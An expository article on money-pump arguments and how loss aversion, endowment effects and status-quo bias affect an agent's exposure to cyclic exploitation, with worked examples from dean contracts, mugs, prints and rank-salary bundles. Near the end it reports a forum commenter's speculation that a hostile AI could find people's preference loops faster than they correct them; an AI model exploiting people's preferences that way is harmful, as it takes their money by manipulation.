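# Endowment effects and status-quo bias as barriers to money pumps

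## What are money pumps, endowment effects and status-quo bias?

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent accepts, that returns the agent to its starting holdings with less money. Philosophers and economists use the idea mainly to argue that preferences that would lead someone through such a series are irrational. The endowment effect and status-quo bias come from experiments on how people choose. The endowment effect is the tendency to ask more for a thing one owns than one would have paid to get it. Status-quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often when one already has it. Both effects are relevant to money pumps because they make people less willing to trade, and a pump requires an agent that will trade.

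### The dean and the three contracts

In an example from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university in 1955 has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. An extra $500 isn't enough to make the candidate accept the next rank down, so she prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate one (B), and the associate one to the assistant one (C). But an extra $1,000 is enough to make her accept the lowest rank, so she prefers C to A.

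The dean knows all this and hints that he wants a bribe. She pays him $20 to swap contract A for contract C. He then mentions the associate professorship, and she pays another $20 to exchange C for B. When he points out that the full professorship is still more prestigious and pays only slightly less, she gives him a third $20 to exchange B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer her contract C again.

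The agent wanted each of these trades. The problem is that her preferences form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, where X ≻ Y means that she prefers X to Y. Whichever item she holds, she prefers one of the others.

Circles of this kind can arise in fairly ordinary ways. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Someone who compares options on three criteria and always chooses the one that is better on two of them can also end up with circular preferences.

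Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The term "money pump" goes back to Edwards, Lindman and Phillips in 1965. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had exploitation in mind. He suggests they may only have wanted to show that a person with such preferences would regret any choice from the three options.

### What the simple pump assumes

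The dean's scheme depends first on the candidate judging each offer by itself, as if it were the only choice she would ever make. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice. An agent that knew the whole sequence in advance could reason backwards from the end. Suppose only the last trade costs anything, so that the agent swaps B for A⁻, which is A less a small payment. The agent can foresee that it would accept that trade, so moving from C to B amounts to ending up with A⁻. Since it prefers C to A⁻, it stops at C, having made one trade that it wanted and paid nothing. Gustafsson finds the standard pump unconvincing for this reason, though he also builds pumps that work on agents who look ahead.

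The money pump also requires the candidate's preferences to stay fixed while she trades. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, state this condition explicitly: an agent that has exchanged A for C must still prefer B to C. The condition is easy to miss because the usual notation doesn't show what the agent currently holds. "B ≻ C" is supposed to be true whether the agent has B, C or neither. But a candidate who has just received the $6,000 contract might well value the $500 she would have to give up for a better title more than she did ten minutes earlier, when it was only a possibility. If so, the dean's second offer fails. The endowment effect matters to money pumps because it challenges this assumption.

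Finally, the agent has to be willing to pay a little for anything it prefers. The reasoning is that someone who strictly prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so there must be a charge small enough that A less the charge still beats B. Without this condition, an agent with circular preferences could escape the pump by never paying. The charge can be a worsening in anything the agent cares about, not only a loss of money. If the smallest coin is larger than the agent's margin, the exploiter can instead charge a small chance of losing a coin, which brings in money only some of the time but still costs the exploiter nothing.

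An owner who is reluctant to part with a thing can still accept this last condition. She may be ready to pay for what she prefers, but owning the thing affects which swaps she prefers.

### The terms

A **reference point** is the state from which an agent measures gains and losses. Having one umbrella is a gain for a person who had none and a loss for a person who had two.

**Loss aversion** means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Most people mind losing a $20 note more than they enjoy finding one. If v(x) is the value that a loss-averse agent puts on a change x from its reference point, with v(0) = 0, then v(w) < −v(−w) for any gain w. After first developing the idea for gambles, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) made it the central assumption of a theory of how consumers choose between goods.

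**Willingness to pay (WTP)** is the most that an agent without a good would pay to get it. **Willingness to accept (WTA)** is the least that an agent who owns the good would accept to give it up. Suppose a woman would pay at most $80 for a second-hand bicycle but, if she already owned it, would not sell it for less than $150. Her WTP is $80 and her WTA is $150. The **endowment effect** is the influence of ownership that raises an agent's WTA above their WTP.

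The **no-trade band** is the range of prices between WTP and WTA, where the agent will neither buy nor sell. At $100, the woman won't sell the bicycle if she owns it or buy it if she doesn't. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an economist they knew who had bought Bordeaux years earlier at about $10 a bottle. The wine would now fetch $200 a bottle at auction. He sometimes drank it, but he would neither sell a bottle at the auction price nor buy another, so that price lies inside his no-trade band.

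Conventional theory allows some gap between the price an owner asks and the price a buyer offers, because a person who owns a bicycle is slightly richer than one who does not. For a coffee mug that difference in wealth is trivial, yet in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's mug markets the typical owner asked about twice what the typical buyer offered. They did not expect loss aversion to affect every sale, since a bicycle dealer who sells from stock does not feel the sale as a loss, and most shoppers do not feel ordinary spending as a loss unless the price seems unusually high.

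**Status-quo bias** means that people choose an option more often when it is the current state. For example, a customer might stay for years on a phone tariff that she would not choose if she were signing up today. The bias does not require her to own anything or name a price.

Writers differ in how they distinguish "endowment effect" from "status-quo bias". Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, treat them as two names for one regularity. Kahneman and colleagues explain both by loss aversion. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found status-quo bias even in questions that mentioned no gains or losses, such as a choice of car colour, and concluded that loss aversion cannot be its only cause. It is therefore safer to use "endowment effect" for the effect of ownership on prices and "status-quo bias" for the effect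 of the current state on choices, and to leave open how far they share a cause.

### Bias, switching costs and liking what one has

A person who keeps choosing the same option may have no status-quo bias, because consistency requires someone who faces the same options with the same preferences to make the same choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day for 26 years, then one day ordered chicken salad and ate that every working day afterwards. His lunches alone don't show whether he was acting from habit or liked ham and cheese and then found something he liked more.

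Switching can also take money or effort. A firm that owns one make of computer system has good reason to buy compatible machines, because replacing everything would be very expensive. Samuelson and Zeckhauser call these obstacles transition costs and list them among the possible explanations of status-quo bias. It is clearer to keep them separate from the bias, because an exploiter who wants a trade badly enough can offer to do the paperwork or pay the fee. That would remove ordinary obstacles to switching, but a bias would remain.

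Their experiments show how to tell the difference. One question asked students to imagine that they had inherited a large sum of money and had to choose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Other students read almost the same story, except that the inheritance was already invested in one of the four, which made four versions besides the neutral one. A student who simply thinks the moderate-risk company is the best investment will choose it in the neutral version too, so the merits of the options cannot explain a difference between versions. The text also said that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant, which rules out the obvious switching costs and leaves the effect of already holding an option.

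The effect was considerable. The authors extrapolate that in a two-candidate election that would be evenly split if neither held office, an incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. They acknowledge that this is an illustration based on questionnaires about imaginary decisions. They also concede that in a couple of the questions, a student might have kept the existing arrangement on the reasonable guess that somebody had chosen it for a reason. Still, the basic finding has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* reran four of the original scenarios in a preregistered online study with American participants and found strong support for the bias in three.

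### Two readings of the reference point

Munro and Sugden point out that economists use "what one has now" in two senses. The reference point can be the agent's current endowment, the goods it owns at this moment, or its customary consumption, the goods it is used to consuming. They give the example of a man who buys a newspaper every morning and is now walking up to the news-stand. If his reference point is his current endowment, he has some coins and no paper, so buying one departs from the status quo, with a gain of a paper and a loss of coins. If it is his customary consumption, he counts as already having a paper, so buying one preserves the status quo and walking past the stand would be a loss.

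Munro and Sugden think the choice of reference point depends on the situation. Customary consumption suits a household that faces the same budget every week and slowly gets used to what it buys. Economists already have a large body of theory about habits that deals with this case. Current endowment suits someone, such as a share trader, who has a series of opportunities to buy and sell over a short time and will consume the goods later. A money pump is a series of this kind, so from here on the reference point is the agent's current holdings unless the text says otherwise.

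If the reference point is whatever the agent holds, every trade moves it. It seems to move quickly. In a 1989 experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, owning a mug or a chocolate bar for a few minutes was enough to make people favour the one they had.

### Why one would expect these preferences to be exploitable

Standard consumer theory gives each person a single ranking of all the bundles of goods they might have, and the ranking does not depend on which bundle they own. A person who owns x and would be just as happy with y should therefore, if they owned y, be just as happy to go back to x. Loss-averse people can violate this rule, so Munro and Sugden replace the single ranking with a family of rankings, one for each reference point. Each ranking may be consistent and free of cycles, but an agent that accepts a trade acquires a new reference point and so judges the next offer by a different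 ranking.

An agent whose preferences depend on what it holds can be exploited. Suppose it prefers chocolate whenever it holds a mug, and a mug whenever it holds chocolate. If someone charges it a cent for each exchange, it will trade back and forth until its money runs out. This takes only two goods, whereas the dean's case took three contracts, and the agent's ranking is never circular at any one moment. Tversky and Kahneman report that changing the reference point often reverses people's preferences, which on its own would suggest that such people are easy to exploit.

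Experimenters, however, mostly find reversals in the opposite direction. Knetsch's participants were given a mug or chocolate and could exchange it for the other, but they showed a marked tendency to keep whichever they had. Their preferences did depend on what they owned, which violates the standard rule, but this made them reluctant to trade. Munro and Sugden observe that an agent who trades back and forth does the exact opposite of what the experiments show, and that every step in a longer circle of trades asks the agent to leave its current position, which it is reluctant to do.

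They write only that the psychology behind these effects will "tend to impede cycles", and they add the absence of cycles to their theory as a separate assumption instead of deriving it from the bias. Their caution is justified because reluctance to trade varies in strength. A candidate who has grown slightly attached to her $6,000 contract may still give it up, and pay $20 as well, if she wants the better title enough.

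## How does a gap between buying and selling prices stop a cycle of trades?

The candidate's attachment to her $6,000 contract stops the dean only if it is strong enough relative to her wish for the better title. We can use loss aversion to put figures on both. The simplest case is a single good that an agent can buy and sell for money, because a pump then needs only two trades, in which the exploiter sells the agent the good at a high price and buys it back at a low one.

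### The price gap for a single good

Mark Dean's lecture notes *Reference Dependent Preferences* (2017) derive the buying and selling prices from a simple model of loss aversion, based on the general theory in Tversky and Kahneman's *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (1991). In the model, the agent compares its mugs and its money separately with what it currently holds. A gain counts at its ordinary value and a loss counts λ times as much, where λ is greater than 1. Each additional dollar has the same value.

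Suppose a mug is worth $4 to the agent and λ = 2. If the agent has no mug and buys one for p dollars, it gains something worth 4 and loses p, which counts as 2p. It will buy as long as 2p is no more than 4, so its WTP is $2. If it owns the mug and sells it for y dollars, it gains y and loses the mug, which counts as 8, so its WTA is $8. If an agent without a mug gets a free choice between a mug and some cash, neither option involves a loss, so it takes the mug if the cash is less than $4 and the cash if it is more. Munro and Sugden list this ordering, with the choice value between WTP and WTA, among the established facts about reference points.

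For a mug worth u, the three values are u/λ (WTP), u, and λu (WTA). WTA is λ² times WTP because the buyer is averse to losing the money and the seller is averse to losing the mug. Even with a λ of 1.5, the selling price is 2.25 times the buying price.

An exploiter can sell the agent the mug for at most $2 and must pay at least $8 to buy it back, so he loses at least $6 each round. To make money, he would need an agent whose WTP is higher than its WTA, but loss aversion makes WTA higher than WTP. An agent that weighed losses half as much as gains would be exploitable, since it would pay $8 for the mug and then sell it for $2. It would always want what it doesn't have, like the agent that trades mugs and chocolate back and forth until its money runs out.

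### Does a buyer feel the money as a loss?

The WTP of $2 assumes that the agent treats the money it spends as a loss, which counts double. If routine spending does not feel like a loss, as Kahneman and colleagues believed, the agent's WTP rises to $4. Its WTA stays at $8, so the no-trade band narrows from $2–$8 to $4–$8.

Researchers have disagreed about which band is right. Novemsky and Kahneman (2005) proposed in *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion* that people do not feel loss aversion for things they give up as intended, such as money in a purchase. But *Testing competing models of loss aversion* (Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues, 2005) broadly supported the view that people do feel the outlay as a loss. That paper was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting hypotheses work together to resolve the dispute.

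Earlier data don't settle the matter either. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, asked some students to price a mug they owned, others to choose between a mug and cash, and others to price a mug they could buy. The medians were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Choosers and buyers nearly agree, which fits a band like $4–$8. When they repeated the experiment at another university and left the price tags on the mugs, the medians were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00, which is closer to $8, $4 and $2.

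The answer makes little difference to a pump that trades only one good. An exploiter who sells the mug for $4 and buys it back for $8 still loses $4 each round.

### A circle of three prints

The dean's candidate had cyclic preferences, rather than different buying and selling prices for the same thing. A gap between those prices doesn't remove the cycle from her preferences. The following example shows how the gap and the cycle interact.

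A collector owns a print of a harbour, and a dealer has two others, a forest and a portrait. If she felt no reluctance to part with what she has, she would pay up to $4 to exchange the harbour for the forest, up to $1 to exchange the forest for the portrait, and up to $1 to exchange the portrait for the harbour. These amounts are the *pulls*. If the dealer charged the full pull each time, the collector would pay $6 a round and end up with the harbour again.

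A person with consistent tastes could not have all three of these preferences. If the harbour were worth $20 to her, the forest $24 and the portrait $25, she would pay $4 to swap the harbour for the forest and $1 to swap the forest for the portrait, but going from the portrait back to the harbour would cost her $5 in value. The gains and losses around the circle would cancel. The collector instead feels a gain of $1 on that last exchange, and the $6 difference between this gain and the $5 loss is what the dealer can take.

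In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) study the same kind of sum for shoppers whose purchases change with prices. In their opening example, a shopper buys one unit of good 1 and two of good 2 when the prices are $1 and $2, but two units of good 1 and one of good 2 when the prices are $2 and $1. The shopper always buys more of the more expensive good. Each time, an arbitrageur sells the shopper the bundle they want, buys the other, cheaper bundle at the same prices, and makes $1. After both purchases, the arbitrageur has the same stock as before and $2 more.

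Lanier and colleagues count profit as a total over all the trades, so an arbitrageur can lose money on some of them and still profit overall. This is possible if and only if the shopper's choices don't fit a single scale of value that counts money linearly. Lanier and colleagues also prove that the arbitrageur's maximum profit equals the least value, in money, that the shopper must have wasted. Their shopper has no special attachment to things already owned.

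### Adding reluctance to the circle

If the collector has that attachment, she wants an extra amount k, the *premium*, to part with whichever print she holds. The most she will pay for an exchange is then the pull minus k. If this is negative, the dealer has to pay her.

With k = $1.50, she will pay $2.50 to go from the harbour to the forest. She won't pay anything to go from the forest to the portrait, or from the portrait to the harbour, because each pull is only $1, which is less than k. A dealer who insists on a fee for every exchange can therefore make only one sale.

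But a dealer can also offer money. He charges her $2.50 for the forest, gives her $0.50 to take the portrait, and gives her another $0.50 to take back the harbour. She ends up with her original print and $1.50 less. (Strictly, he needs to offer about a cent more than $0.50 each time, since she is indifferent at exactly that price.)

The table gives the most she will pay for each exchange at different premiums. A minus sign means that the dealer must pay her.

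| Premium k | Harbour to forest | Forest to portrait | Portrait to harbour | Dealer's profit per round, fees only | Dealer's profit per round, with subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $0.50 | $3.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| $1.50 | $2.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | blocked | $1.50 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | blocked | $0 |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | −$2.00 | −$2.00 | blocked | −$3.00 |

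Subsidies expose the dealer to a risk that fees do not. If the collector starts with the harbour, she pays him $2.50 before he pays her anything. If she starts with the forest, he must pay her $0.50 twice before he earns anything, and she can then stop trading, keeping the harbour and an extra dollar.

### The rule for any circle

Let dᵢ be the pull of exchange i and kᵢ the premium for giving up what the agent holds at that point. The agent accepts exchange i at a fee of fᵢ if fᵢ ≤ dᵢ − kᵢ, where a negative fee is a payment to the agent.

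If the exploiter only charges fees, he needs every pull to be larger than its premium. A single exchange with kᵢ ≥ dᵢ blocks the circle, however much the agent wants the others. If he can pay subsidies, the most he can take in a round is the sum of the pulls minus the sum of the premiums. The pump is then unprofitable only when

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ ≥ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

The rule also applies to the mug. Getting a mug has a pull of 4 and giving it up has a pull of −4, which add up to zero. The premiums are $2 for buying (the agent pays $2 instead of $4) and $4 for selling (it asks $8 instead of $4). Together they equal the $6 that the exploiter lost on each round.

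This arithmetic is an illustration, not a published theorem. Economists who treat the problem formally put conditions on preferences instead. The arithmetic also depends on assumptions, and changing them can make the agent harder or easier to exploit.

The sum rule assumes that the collector values money linearly, so that a dollar she pays matters as much as a dollar she receives. If she feels fees as losses that count double, she will pay only half as much. With k = $1.50, the dealer could charge $1.25 for the forest and would still have to give her $1.00 in subsidies, leaving him $0.25. His profit would disappear at k = $1.60 instead of $2, so the sum rule sets k higher than necessary for an agent that hates spending.

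Another is that she considers one offer at a time. If the dealer proposed the whole round at once, he would be asking her to pay $1.50 for the print already on her wall. But looking only a little way ahead might make her more vulnerable. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler point out that an owner has no reason to hesitate to sell something if she can easily buy a perfect substitute for less. A collector who notices that the dealer always has the other prints in stock might give hers up more readily.

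The example also assumes that she becomes attached to each new print as soon as she has it, as people did with Knetsch's mugs and chocolate. But Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler mention informal pilot studies in which the effect seemed weaker when people received only a right to collect the good later. A dealer might therefore face smaller premiums if he traded claim slips instead of prints.

### How large is the premium likely to be?

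If giving up a mug worth $4 feels like losing $8, the premium is $4, the full value of the mug. Premiums of that size on each print would add up to $12, twice what is needed to stop the dealer. But people don't always feel an exchange as the loss of a whole object. Munro and Sugden suggest that a consumer might be reluctant to swap chocolate for cola but happy to swap Cadbury chocolate for Nestlé. The premium probably depends on what the agent would lose in the exchange, which may be very little when the two things are similar.

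It is hard to imagine Gustafsson's coffee drinker becoming attached to a cup with two lumps of sugar, so the premium for giving up a cup is close to zero. Almost any preference for the next cup is therefore enough for a money pump, though the drinker would probably pay only pennies for each swap.

The dean's contracts are a better test because each exchange involves a real sacrifice. The candidate's original preferences imply that one step in rank is worth more than $500 to her and that two steps together are worth less than $1,000. If losses count double, she will refuse to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, even if she doesn't have to pay the $20 bribe. She would gain $1,000 in salary but lose two ranks, which are worth at least as much as one, so the loss would count for more than $1,000. If she already had the assistant professorship, she would also refuse to move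 back up, because each step would cost her $500 in salary, which counts as $1,000, for a rank worth less than that. The dean would therefore have to pay her to make any of these exchanges.

Milder loss aversion may not stop the cycle. Suppose she values one step in rank at $600 and two steps at $700, and losses count 1.1 times as much as gains. She then accepts the assistant professorship, because she gains $1,000 in salary and the loss of two steps in rank counts as $770. She also accepts each step back up, because the higher rank is worth $600 to her and the loss of $500 in salary counts as $550, which leaves enough to pay the $20. If losses count 1.2 times as much as gains, the $500 counts as $600, and she will no longer pay anything to move up.

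### A band compared with a transaction cost

A postage fee would discourage the collector in much the same way as a premium. Suppose she has no attachment to her prints but must pay a carrier $1.50 for every exchange. As before, she will pay the dealer at most $2.50 for the forest, and he will have to give her $0.50 for each of the other two exchanges, so his profit is $1.50 a round.

She now loses much more, though, spending $6 a round, of which $1.50 goes to the dealer and $4.50 to the carrier. With a premium of $1.50, she loses only the $1.50 that goes to the dealer, because the premium affects which offers she accepts but is not paid to anyone.

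The dealer can also reduce the cost of postage. If he can deliver a print himself for $0.20, he can offer free delivery and make $5.40 a round. But he must still pay her the full $1.50 she wants for parting with a print. Munro and Sugden make a related point about markets: if people's preferences formed a cycle as their holdings changed, they could keep trading the same goods endlessly, limited only by transaction costs.

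Transaction costs, such as the bother of trading or confusion about the rules, do not explain the price gap in the experiments. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler checked this by having the same students trade tokens before they traded mugs, pens and binoculars. Each student could redeem a token for a set amount of cash, and the rules were otherwise the same. Over four experiments, the students made 91% of the token trades that standard theory predicts but only 31% of the predicted trades in real goods.

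The band disappears in the token markets, because selling a token is like selling a $5 bill for $6, and nobody feels a loss on that. This doesn't make a pump possible, because the tokens' cash values rank them all on a single scale. A person who trades prints for a living may also feel no loss on a sale, like the bicycle dealer. If that person still chooses prints by eye, with tastes that run in a circle, there is no premium to slow a pump.

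### When a narrow band is enough

A premium doesn't change the collector's circular tastes, but the larger it is, the more rounds of trading the dealer needs to take her money. If she has $100 to spend, he can take her round the circle 16 times when k is zero, 22 times when it is $0.50, and 66 times when it is $1.50. He could still take her money at $1.90, but it would take more than 300 rounds. At $2 or more, he has nothing to gain.

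That calculation leaves out the dealer's effort. If each exchange costs him $0.50 in effort, a premium of $1.50 is already enough to remove his profit. Contributors to a 2013 forum thread, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, gave such costs as one reason why real money pumps are so hard to find. The original poster suggested that the gain on each trade might usually be too small to bother with. A commenter added that an exploiter has to spend resources finding someone's circular preferences, and that the victim will probably notice and change them after a few rounds.

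These were guesses, but they are easy to add to the example. Suppose the dealer spends $10 discovering the collector's tastes and she catches on after three rounds. With no premium, he collects $18 and makes $8. With a $1 premium, he collects $9 and loses $1, even though the premium is only half of what the sum rule requires. The same commenter thought that a hostile AI would probably find such loops far faster than a person could correct them. An exploiter that fast would spend little on the search, so the premium would have to be close to the full $2.

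## Which reference-dependent preferences are safe from cycles?

In the collector's example, we picked the premiums ourselves. Tversky and Kahneman offer a theory of where such reluctance to trade comes from, so we can check whether loss aversion always produces enough of it to prevent cycles. A loss-averse agent will not swap two things back and forth, but it may still trade in a cycle among three.

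### One ranking for each reference point

Munro and Sugden restate the theory in a general form, using the family of rankings described earlier, one for each reference point. Each ranking covers every pair of bundles and puts more of a good above less of it. The unusual assumptions concern how the ranking changes with the reference point.

Suppose an agent is comparing a bundle with two bags of coffee to one with four bags but less of something else. If the agent's reference point rises from two bags to three, the two-bag bundle goes from no change in coffee to a loss, and loss aversion shifts the agent's ranking towards the four-bag bundle.

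Under diminishing sensitivity, the difference between two bundles on the same side of the reference point matters no more when both are further from that point. An agent used to having no coffee sees two and four bags as gains of two and four. An agent used to one bag sees them as gains of one and three, so the difference between them matters at least as much to it. The same holds for losses. Someone used to ten bags cares no more about the difference between two and four than someone used to five.

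Munro and Sugden think that a simpler special case lies behind these assumptions, and Kahneman confirmed to them that he and Tversky had started from it. In this *additive form*, the value of a bundle x to an agent with reference point r is

u(x, r) = Σᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ),

where xᵢ − rᵢ is the change in good i and vᵢ gives the value of that change, with vᵢ(0) = 0. An agent that holds r accepts x if the total is at least zero. The $4 mug with λ = 2 was a case with two goods, mugs and money.

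In the additive form, nobody can pump a loss-averse agent with only two bundles. Suppose the agent trades y for x and later x for y. Whatever it gains in one trade, it loses in the other. Loss aversion means that v(w) + v(−w) is negative for every change w, so the values of the two trades add up to less than zero. At least one of the trades therefore has negative value, and the agent would refuse it.

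### Straight-line values

Longer cycles are harder to rule out, because the agent might gain two units one at a time and then lose both at once. Whether the agent is safe from them depends on the shape of the value function v. The simplest v is a straight line on each side of zero, where gaining a unit of good i adds aᵢ and losing one subtracts λaᵢ, with λ greater than 1.

Let the score of a bundle be W(x) = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, which ignores loss aversion and counts each unit at its value as a gain. In any trade, let G be the value of what the agent receives and L the value of what it gives up, both counted this way. The agent accepts only if G ≥ λL, so its score changes by G − L ≥ (λ − 1)L. If the agent gives anything up, L is positive and the score rises. If it gives nothing up, it gets something free, and the score also rises.

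Every trade the agent accepts therefore raises W. A cycle would return W to its starting value, and a money pump would lower it, so this agent can't complete either.

In the mug example, W is 4 points per mug plus 1 point per dollar. Buying the mug at $2 raises W by 2, and selling it at $8 raises W by 4. These gains add up to the $6 the exploiter lost on each round.

The argument still works if each further unit gained is worth less and each further unit lost hurts more. Each value curve then lies below some straight line through zero, and the slopes of these lines can serve as W's weights. Munro and Sugden state this result in an endnote without proof.

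The collector has no such score, because her pulls do not cancel around the circle.

### A loss-averse agent that goes in a circle

Tversky and Kahneman make the opposite assumption about losses, that each further unit lost hurts less. Munro and Sugden use three bundles of two goods to show that this can make a circle possible. They don't name the goods, but the bundles match the dean's contracts if we call the first good rank and the second salary. The assistant professorship is then (1, 3), the associate professorship (2, 2) and the full professorship (3, 1). The agent values changes like this:

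| Change | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 | +13 | +17 |
| Gain of 1 | +12 | +9 |
| Loss of 1 | −13 | −10 |
| Loss of 2 | −14 | −18 |

The agent is loss-averse about both goods, since every loss counts for more than an equal gain. If it holds (1, 3) and is offered (2, 2), it gains a unit of rank (+12) and loses a unit of salary (−10), for a total of +2, so it accepts. It also accepts the move from (2, 2) to (3, 1), which involves the same changes. Moving from (3, 1) back to (1, 3) loses it two units of rank (−14) and gains it two of salary (+17), for a total of +3, so it accepts again. The agent is back where it started, and a dealer could have charged it a little for each trade.

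Most of the damage comes from rank. The agent gained two units of rank in separate steps worth 12 each, then gave up both at once for a loss of only 14. Its reference point was always its current holdings, so it got used to each promotion before the next offer came, and the second promotion felt as good as the first.

The loss aversion here is mild, but stronger loss aversion doesn't guarantee safety from cycles. Suppose that λ is 2, the value of money is linear, and gaining n mugs at once is worth 4√n dollars, so one mug is worth $4 and 25 are worth $20. A dealer sells the agent 25 mugs one at a time at $2 each, collecting $50, then offers to buy them all back together. Losing 25 mugs at once counts as twice $20, so the agent accepts anything over $40, and the dealer makes almost $10.

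With 16 mugs the dealer would only break even. In general, he needs the average value of a mug in the lot to be less than 1/λ² of the value of a single mug, where λ² is the same factor that separated the buying price from the selling price of one mug. The stronger the loss aversion, the more the value curve must bend before a pump works, but a dealer who can trade in large lots can exploit a fairly gentle bend.

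### How likely is the bend?

It is doubtful that losses have this shape when nothing is uncertain. The idea comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choices between gambles, where people often take risks to avoid a loss. When outcomes are certain, the same shape implies that someone who has to give things up would rather keep all of one good than some of each.

Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, tested this with real consumer goods. The same people made risky and riskless choices over the same two goods, for both gains and losses. Their risky choices followed prospect theory. In the riskless choices they favoured mixtures for losses as well as gains, so the bend that a pump needs did not appear. The paper limits this conclusion to the type of goods it examined, and mentions earlier studies that found the bend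 in people's own judgements of value or in choices spread over time.

Munro and Sugden had already doubted that people have diminishing sensitivity to losses. If a small fall in income left a household just short of the money for its usual shopping, diminishing sensitivity would lead it to cut back on one good and keep buying the usual amount of everything else. They knew of no evidence that people do this, and they found that diminishing sensitivity did not help explain the experiments on reference points.

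Data on ordinary purchases may not settle which reference-dependent preferences are safe from cycles. The economists Laura Blow and Vincent Crawford concluded in 2024 that reference-dependent models can fit virtually any consumer demand data unless sensitivity is constant, as with straight-line values, and the researcher can model the reference point.

The mug dealer also relies on an implausible feature of the additive form. The agent pays $2 for its 25th mug because only the change counts, not how many mugs it already has. Munro and Sugden point out that, at fixed prices, such an agent will repeat any trade it likes until it runs out of the good it is giving up. This happens even with linear values. Someone who values mugs at $4 and can buy them at $1.50 will keep buying until the money is gone. This is not a pump, because the buyer ends up with many mugs and a higher W, but it is implausible.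 Tversky and Kahneman's general theory does not require the additive form, so it does not predict this behavior.

### Assuming that there are no cycles

Munro and Sugden respond by replacing the assumptions about loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. In their theory, the agent's ranking from each reference point meets the usual conditions of consumer theory, including a taste for mixtures, and it changes only slightly when the reference point does. They also assume *weak acyclicity*, which means that if an agent can get from x to y by a series of exchanges, each of which it is willing to make given what it holds at the time, then it does not strictly prefer x once it holds y.

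Weak acyclicity rules out money pumps. A pump takes the agent from x to x⁻, which is x with less money. Because the agent prefers more money, it strictly prefers x when it holds x⁻, and the condition excludes that preference in an agent that has willingly traded from x to x⁻.

Munro and Sugden justify the condition partly by its similarity to a rule in standard theory, that a consumer's choices must not form a cycle. The economist Paul Samuelson defended that rule by pointing out that a consumer who broke it would be open to a money pump. Munro and Sugden extend it to choices made from changing reference points. They also suggest that people who take part in markets would learn not to have exploitable preferences. Their psychological reason, described earlier, is that every step in a cycle requires the agent to leave its current position.

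This does not adequately explain why reluctant traders are safe. The agent with the rank and salary values is reluctant at every step but still completes the cycle, so loss aversion does not imply weak acyclicity. Munro and Sugden write that money-pump arguments have no force against their theory, which is true because they assumed it. The learning argument might apply to an experienced trader, but it hardly applies to someone meeting the dealer for the first time.

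They do prove that endowment effects and weak acyclicity are compatible, by constructing preferences that have both:

u(x, r) = A(r) [Σᵢ γᵢ rᵢ^(ρ−β) xᵢ^β]^(1/β).

The γᵢ are weights on the goods, A(r) is a scaling factor that does not affect choices, and ρ and β control how easily one good makes up for another, with β no greater than ρ and ρ less than 1. Behind these changing preferences there is a fixed score,

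ν(x) = [Σᵢ γᵢ xᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ),

which Munro and Sugden call long-run utility. No trade that the agent accepts lowers ν, and no trade that it strictly prefers leaves ν unchanged.

For example, let the two goods be apples and pears, with equal weights, ρ = ½ and β = −1. An agent with four of each will give up an apple only for at least two pears. After trading one apple for two pears, it has three apples and six pears, and it will give at most 0.9 of a pear to get the apple back. Its score rises from 4.00 to 4.37 after the first trade and to 4.53 after the second. Someone who tried to pump this agent would lose 1.1 pears a round.

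The price gap in this model disappears if the apple is traded in very thin slices and the agent gets used to each new holding. The total price the agent asks for the apple then falls towards 1.14 pears, the amount that just keeps ν constant, and buying it back in thin slices costs the same. The agent is still safe from a pump, because its score never falls, but it has lost most of the reluctance that made it ask for two pears. Munro and Sugden note this effect, which arises because the value curves are smooth. A kink at the reference point, like the one in the mug example, prevents the effect by making even the smallest loss count extra.

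### Reluctance on top of a consistent taste

A better explanation would derive safety from a more basic fact about status-quo bias. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) starts with how an agent chooses when it has no status quo, and assumes that those choices are consistent, so that a single scale U describes them. An agent that already holds x considers only the options that appeal to it from the perspective of x, and takes the one with the highest U. It can always keep x, so it never moves to an option with a lower U.

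The important assumption is that if the agent would give up x to get y, then it would also choose y over x if it held neither, and would keep y if it already had it. Owning x can therefore stop the agent from making a trade it would otherwise favour, but cannot make it want a trade it would otherwise reject. This is plausible for someone who stays in a job out of attachment. If she does leave for another job, we expect she would also have picked the new one had she been unemployed.

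Under this assumption, the agent is safe from cycles because its underlying tastes are consistent. Its reluctance to trade neither causes a cycle nor prevents one. The dean's candidate, whose preferences among the contracts form a cycle whatever she holds, does not satisfy the model.

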